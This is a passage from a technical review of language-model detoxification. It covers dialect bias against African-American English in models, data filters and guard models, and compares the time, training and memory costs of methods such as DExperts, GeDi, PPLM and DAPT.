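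The same warning applies to training filters. A model that learned perfectly from filtered text would write as if its output had been filtered, with the same bias and the same small increase in loss. Welbl and colleagues therefore recommend using these tests only to demonstrate bias, since a small loss gap can't rule it out. To check whether a group has disappeared from the output, a developer can count how often the model mentions it before and after detoxification.

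### Dialect gaps and biased filters in 2025 and 2026

Current models still predict African-American English much less well than standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 tweets in the dialect, and a Gemini model's translations of them into standard English, to test six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to narrow the gap by steering the models towards African-American English. They computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors for the two dialects and added it in the four layers that mattered most.

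| Model | Perplexity, African-American English | Perplexity, standard English | Ratio | Change with steering, African-American English | Change with steering, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 | −13.3% | +4.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 | −3.5% | +19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 | −6.6% | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 | −6.9% | +0.7% |
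| Gemma 3 27B | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 | −8.6% | +0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 | −5.3% | +1.3% |

Most of these ratios are higher than the factor of about 3 for GPT-2 Medium. The tweets are different, and standard English written by another language model is probably easier to predict than a person's rewriting, so the higher ratios don't show that the gap has grown, though they make it unlikely that larger models have closed it. The study includes no versions of the models without safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that training.

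Steering reduced the gap only slightly, but three native speakers who compared 200 pairs of continuations found the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered text a better match in 10%. The researchers didn't measure toxicity, so it is unclear whether developers could combine steering with a detoxification method without making the output more toxic.

The classifiers that developers use to clean training data also remain biased. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, quality and toxicity on web documents, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African-American English than the mainstream variety. The makers of C4 removed every document containing a word on a banned list, which by the same study's count eliminated about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had identified as African-American English. That classifier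 makes many mistakes, since native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three guard models, which check prompts and answers while a system is in use. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mention transgender people, compared with 21.5% for cisgender people, and 30.1% of sentences that mention women, compared with 19.4% for men. Every sentence in this comparison had already been flagged by at least one of the four filters, so these rates do not apply to ordinary text. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The researchers had chosen many of those sentences because the systems disagreed about them, so the share of mistakes in normal use is probably lower.

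In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters removed harmful content but also reduced the presence of vulnerable groups in the data. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African-American English in reward models, which score a model's answers while developers train it to be helpful and harmless. An instruction-tuned model could therefore acquire this bias without a separate detoxification step.

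Fixed-text tests in other languages give mixed results. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) detoxified an Aya model with 8 billion parameters by training it in one language, and measured its perplexity on neutral text in seven languages. Training in Spanish raised the average perplexity from 35 to 123, but training in German lowered it by 11 and training in Arabic lowered it by 5. The paper concludes that detoxification harms general knowledge, which fits the Spanish result much better than the German and Arabic ones.

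### Keeping toxic text in the training data

A possible remedy is to filter less toxic text out of the training data and steer the model away from toxicity after training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. They expected models trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so that steering against it would disturb less of what the models had learned. They steered by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary web text.

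| Training data and steering | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 31.15 | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean, medium | 20.41 | 28.31 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 13.33 | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, none | 46.08 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 20.09 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 14.28 | 8.19 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the toxic data made the model worse. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic data was about as non-toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss. Its advantage was much larger on ToxiGen, where it beat even the clean model with the strongest steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappeared with stronger steering. Raising the share of toxic data above 10% made the steered model more toxic again.

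This approach would avoid the mistakes of a training-data filter, but Li and colleagues report loss only on general web text, which would barely change if the model got worse at a dialect. Their toxic data also came from a forum with a lot of abuse of minorities, a poor source for learning how those groups write or how others write about them respectfully. Training on documents that a filter had wrongly rejected might teach this better.

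## Measured time and computing cost

In 2021, Liu and colleagues found that DExperts and GeDi took two to four times as long as unmodified GPT-2 Large to generate a continuation on the same graphics processor (GPU). PPLM took 270 times as long, and DAPT took no extra time. Other researchers measured very different slowdowns for the same methods, mainly because they ran the models differently.

### Seconds per continuation

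Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on an NVIDIA Quadro 6000. In the table, the expected multiple is what the slowdown would be if time depended only on how many parameters each token passes through. The last column shows the measured time multiplied by 250,000, the total number of continuations for 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each.

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Multiple of GPT-2's time | Expected multiple | Full test on one GPU |
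|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large or DAPT | 0.094 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 hours |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.186 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 12.9 hours |
| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.240 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 16.7 hours |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.248 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 17.2 hours |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 hours |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.334 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 23.2 hours |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | more than 20 | 73 days |

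For each token, DAPT needs one forward pass, DExperts and GeDi need three, and PPLM runs the base model forwards and backwards ten times. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts needs two passes because it reuses the base model's output as the expert's.

Liu and colleagues write that DExperts takes 2 to 3 times as long as the base model, but they report 3.6 times for the version with large helper models. Their human ratings and GPT-3 Ada results both come from this version, which is the slowest. Medium helpers gave almost the same toxicity and perplexity in 28% less time than large ones, so they look like the better choice.

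Every version of DExperts took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds longer than expected from its parameter count. The extra time barely varied, which suggests that it comes from work that doesn't depend on the size of the helpers, such as combining the models' scores for some 50,000 tokens at each step. Small helpers may also save less time than expected from their size, because layers have to run one after another and GPT-2 Small has a third of GPT-2 Large's layers but only a sixth of its parameters.

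GeDi was 15% slower than DExperts with medium helpers, although both pass each token through the same number of parameters. GeDi also sorts and filters the whole vocabulary, and it ran on its developers' own code, so the difference may have little to do with the method itself.

### How PPLM's cost limited the tests

Testing PPLM on the full 10,000 prompts would have occupied the GPU for 73 days. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, which still took about a week. They tuned PPLM on twenty other prompts, searching over five step sizes and 10, 20, 40 or 60 gradient steps per token. If they tried every combination with 25 continuations per prompt, and if time grew in proportion to the number of steps, the search took more than nine days. That would be longer than the test itself, which may explain why they tuned on so few prompts.

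Gehman and colleagues faced a longer computation in 2020 because their benchmark has about 99,000 prompts. They measured 14 seconds per continuation for PPLM and 0.2 seconds for GPT-2. At 25 continuations per prompt, the full benchmark would take 401 days for PPLM and 5.7 days for GPT-2 on one GPU. They reduced the PPLM run to 10,000 prompts with 10 continuations each, which would take about 16 days.

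In the same 16 days, Gehman and colleagues could have run PPLM on 4,000 prompts with the usual 25 continuations each. The standard error of its toxicity probability would still have been below 0.01, and its scores would have been comparable with those of the other methods.

Scoring the text can take longer than generating it. Surana and colleagues report that the free tier of the Perspective API accepts one request per second. At that rate, 250,000 continuations take almost three days to score, about three times as long as large DExperts takes to generate them.

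### Why PPLM's slowdown ranges from 8 to 270 times

Four studies timed PPLM against unmodified GPT-2. The next table converts their results to seconds per token, assuming the continuations in the 2020 and 2021 comparisons had the full 20 tokens.

| Study | Base model | GPT-2 alone | PPLM | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Small alone, Medium with PPLM | 0.010 | 0.70 | 70 |
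| *GeDi* | XL | 0.060 | 3.116 | 52 |
| Liu and colleagues | Large | 0.0047 | 1.27 | 270 |
| Xu and colleagues | Large | 0.043 | 0.330 | 7.7 |

In the two studies of GPT-2 Large, Xu and colleagues measured a time per token for the unmodified model nine times as long as Liu and colleagues did. Batching is a more likely reason than slower hardware, since Xu and colleagues used a V100, a data-centre GPU. A GPU can extend many continuations at once in little more time than it needs for one, so dividing the total time by the number of continuations gives a very low time for each. If Liu and colleagues generated ordinary text in batches but ran PPLM on one text at a time, their factor of 270 includes both PPLM's extra computation and the loss of batching. Their PPLM time is about 30 times the 0.043 seconds that Xu and colleagues measured for the unmodified model, which is close to what ten forward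 and ten backward passes should take.

Ten gradient steps should take about 21 times as long as ordinary generation, and three steps about 7 times as long. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of steps, but the factor of 7.7 suggests about three rather than ten. Their PPLM may therefore have steered less than the published version, which could be one reason why it hardly reduced toxicity in their test.

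The factor of 70 reported in 2020 compares PPLM running on GPT-2 Medium with GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Medium has 2.9 times as many parameters, so if time grows in proportion to parameters, PPLM was only about 24 times slower than GPT-2 Medium alone. Gehman and colleagues also wrote a special script to generate GPT-2's text in batches, and spread the work over two GPUs of very different capacity.

*GeDi* has the most controlled comparison, using the same base model throughout, ten steps and texts of 256 tokens. These measurements suggest that PPLM with ten steps takes roughly 20 to 50 times as long as GPT-2 when both generate one text at a time. For a service that handles many users at once, the factor of 270 may be more realistic, unless its developers find a way to run PPLM in batches too.

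### Why DExperts was ten times slower in 2026

Surana and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per continuation for GPT-2 Small and 2.0 seconds for DExperts, a tenfold slowdown. They attribute it to running three models, combining their scores and accessing more memory. Running three models of equal size accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a further factor of more than three to explain. Because their base model and both helpers were the same size, the closest 2021 comparison is DExperts with large helpers on GPT-2 Large, which took 3.6 times as long as its base model.

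Differences in software could easily produce a gap of that size. When Pozzobon and colleagues tested DExperts for *GOODTRIEVER*, the code released in 2021 took 0.19 seconds per continuation and their own version took 0.033. They attribute the difference to different versions of the underlying libraries. GPT-2 Large alone took 0.0107 seconds on the same type of GPU, an A100, so DExperts was 3.1 times slower in their code. Comparing the old DExperts code with the new GPT-2 code would have given a factor of 18.

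Surana and colleagues may have had a similar mismatch. Another possible cause is code that reprocesses the entire text for each new token instead of storing the results for earlier tokens, as efficient programs do. This would slow all three models in DExperts.

On the ToxiGen prompts, which contain implicit hate, the average time rose from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds. DExperts performs the same calculation for every token, whether or not the text is hard to detoxify. If these continuations had 30 tokens instead of 20, that alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds, and longer prompts could account for the rest. Surana and colleagues instead attribute the increase to DExperts working harder on difficult prompts, and call it a "double penalty" because DExperts also fails more often on them.

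### Cheaper ways to steer

GeDi added 58% to the time per token on GPT-2 XL in its developers' test, compared with 194% on the smaller GPT-2 Large in 2021. Xu and colleagues' own method, which needed only one small helper model, added 42%.

GOODTRIEVER replaces DExperts' two helpers with two searchable collections, one of toxic text and one of non-toxic text. At each step, it looks up passages similar to the current one and uses the words that followed them to adjust the scores, with the same formula as DExperts. It took 0.0189 seconds per continuation, 43% less than DExperts, and its output was about as toxic.

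Some recent methods add almost no running time. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes one that applies a small projection to the model's internal vectors at each step. On Mistral 7B, it raised the time per token from 0.01645 to 0.01694 seconds, or 3%. This measurement excludes the first token, and therefore the time spent processing the prompt.

### Training time

DAPT generates text at full speed only after a long training run. Liu and colleagues don't list its training time, but the times for their helper models allow an estimate. The large expert processed 91.9 million tokens in 14 hours and 35 minutes. DAPT trained a model of the same size on 63.5 million tokens, three times over, so on the same GPU it should have taken

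$$\frac{3 \times 63.5}{91.9} \times 14.6 \approx 30 \text{ hours}$$

The large anti-expert learned from far less text and took only 1 hour and 37 minutes. Both large helpers together needed 16.2 hours, 14 hours less than DAPT. But DExperts then spends an extra 0.240 seconds on every continuation, so DAPT becomes cheaper overall after

$$\frac{14 \times 3600}{0.240} \approx 210{,}000 \text{ continuations}$$

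A service that writes one continuation per second would reach that number in two and a half days. Smaller helpers postpone the point considerably:

| Helpers | Training, both models | Extra time per continuation | DAPT is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1 hours | 0.092 seconds | 1.1 million continuations |
| Medium | 7.9 hours | 0.146 seconds | 550,000 continuations |
| Large | 16.2 hours | 0.240 seconds | 210,000 continuations |

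If a developer downloads the finished large helpers, or trains them for a few minutes on 650 comments, DExperts uses less total computing than DAPT up to about 450,000 continuations. None of these figures account for how much toxicity each method removed, and DExperts removed much more. On these figures, DExperts is the better choice for experiments, and DAPT is better for a busy service that can accept its weaker effect. DExperts also lets a developer reuse one pair of helpers across base models that share a vocabulary, while DAPT requires training each model separately.

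Training takes longer for newer models. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that training the toxic models DExperts needs for GPT-2 XL and three models with about 7 billion parameters took about 23.5 hours on an A100. LM-Steer, which learns a small add-on for each model, took 2.7 hours for all four. The UniDetox method needs only one toxic model, a version of GPT-2 XL that took 2.5 hours to train, and uses it to generate a set of detoxifying texts. Developers can then train any other model on these texts, which adds time for each model.

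### Memory

At four bytes per parameter, the weights of GPT-2 Large take up 3.1 gigabytes. GeDi's helper raises this to 4.5 gigabytes, and DExperts' helpers raise it to between 4.1 and 9.3 gigabytes, depending on their size. DAPT adds no weights. PPLM adds only a tiny classifier, but its backward passes require the GPU to keep intermediate results that ordinary generation can discard.

These amounts are small for current hardware, but a 7-billion-parameter base model and two helper models of the same size would need 42 gigabytes even at two bytes per parameter. That is more than the 40-gigabyte A100s used in the *GOODTRIEVER* tests can hold. Surana and colleagues also reported memory problems, although the weights of their three small models should occupy only about 1.5 gigabytes.

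Pozzobon and colleagues report that GOODTRIEVER has a third as many parameters as DExperts, but their count excludes its text collections, which store a vector for each of 51 million tokens. At 1,280 two-byte numbers per vector, the collections would take up about 130 gigabytes without compression. Much smaller collections, with 1.5 million tokens in total, reduced toxicity at least as well and would need less than 4 gigabytes.

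### Drawing several outputs

Output filtering needs no helper model during generation, but it may have to generate more than once. Four continuations from GPT-2 Large would take 0.376 seconds at the 2021 speed, slightly more than one from DExperts with large helpers. A filter that stops at the first acceptable text is much cheaper. If it rejects each text with probability $r$ and draws at most four, the average number of draws is

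$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3$$

Surana and colleagues measured a 4.2% toxicity rate for GPT-2 Small. At that rate, a filter that rejected exactly the toxic texts would need 1.04 draws on average, not counting the time to run the classifier. For a prompt with $r = 0.5$, the average is 1.9 draws, which still takes less generation time than DExperts with small helpers. A strict filter that also rejects many harmless texts would lose some of this advantage.

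Some users wait longer than the average, because a rejected text means starting again. A service can avoid this by generating all four continuations in one batch, but that takes more computation. Batching doesn't work when the model revises its own answer, since each revision depends on the one before. *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) timed such a method, called moral self-correction, on one prompt at a time and found that it took as long as generating several responses. Filtering also prevents a chat service from showing words as the model writes them, because the classifier has to check the finished text first. DExperts and GeDi intervene before each word appears, so users can start reading at once.
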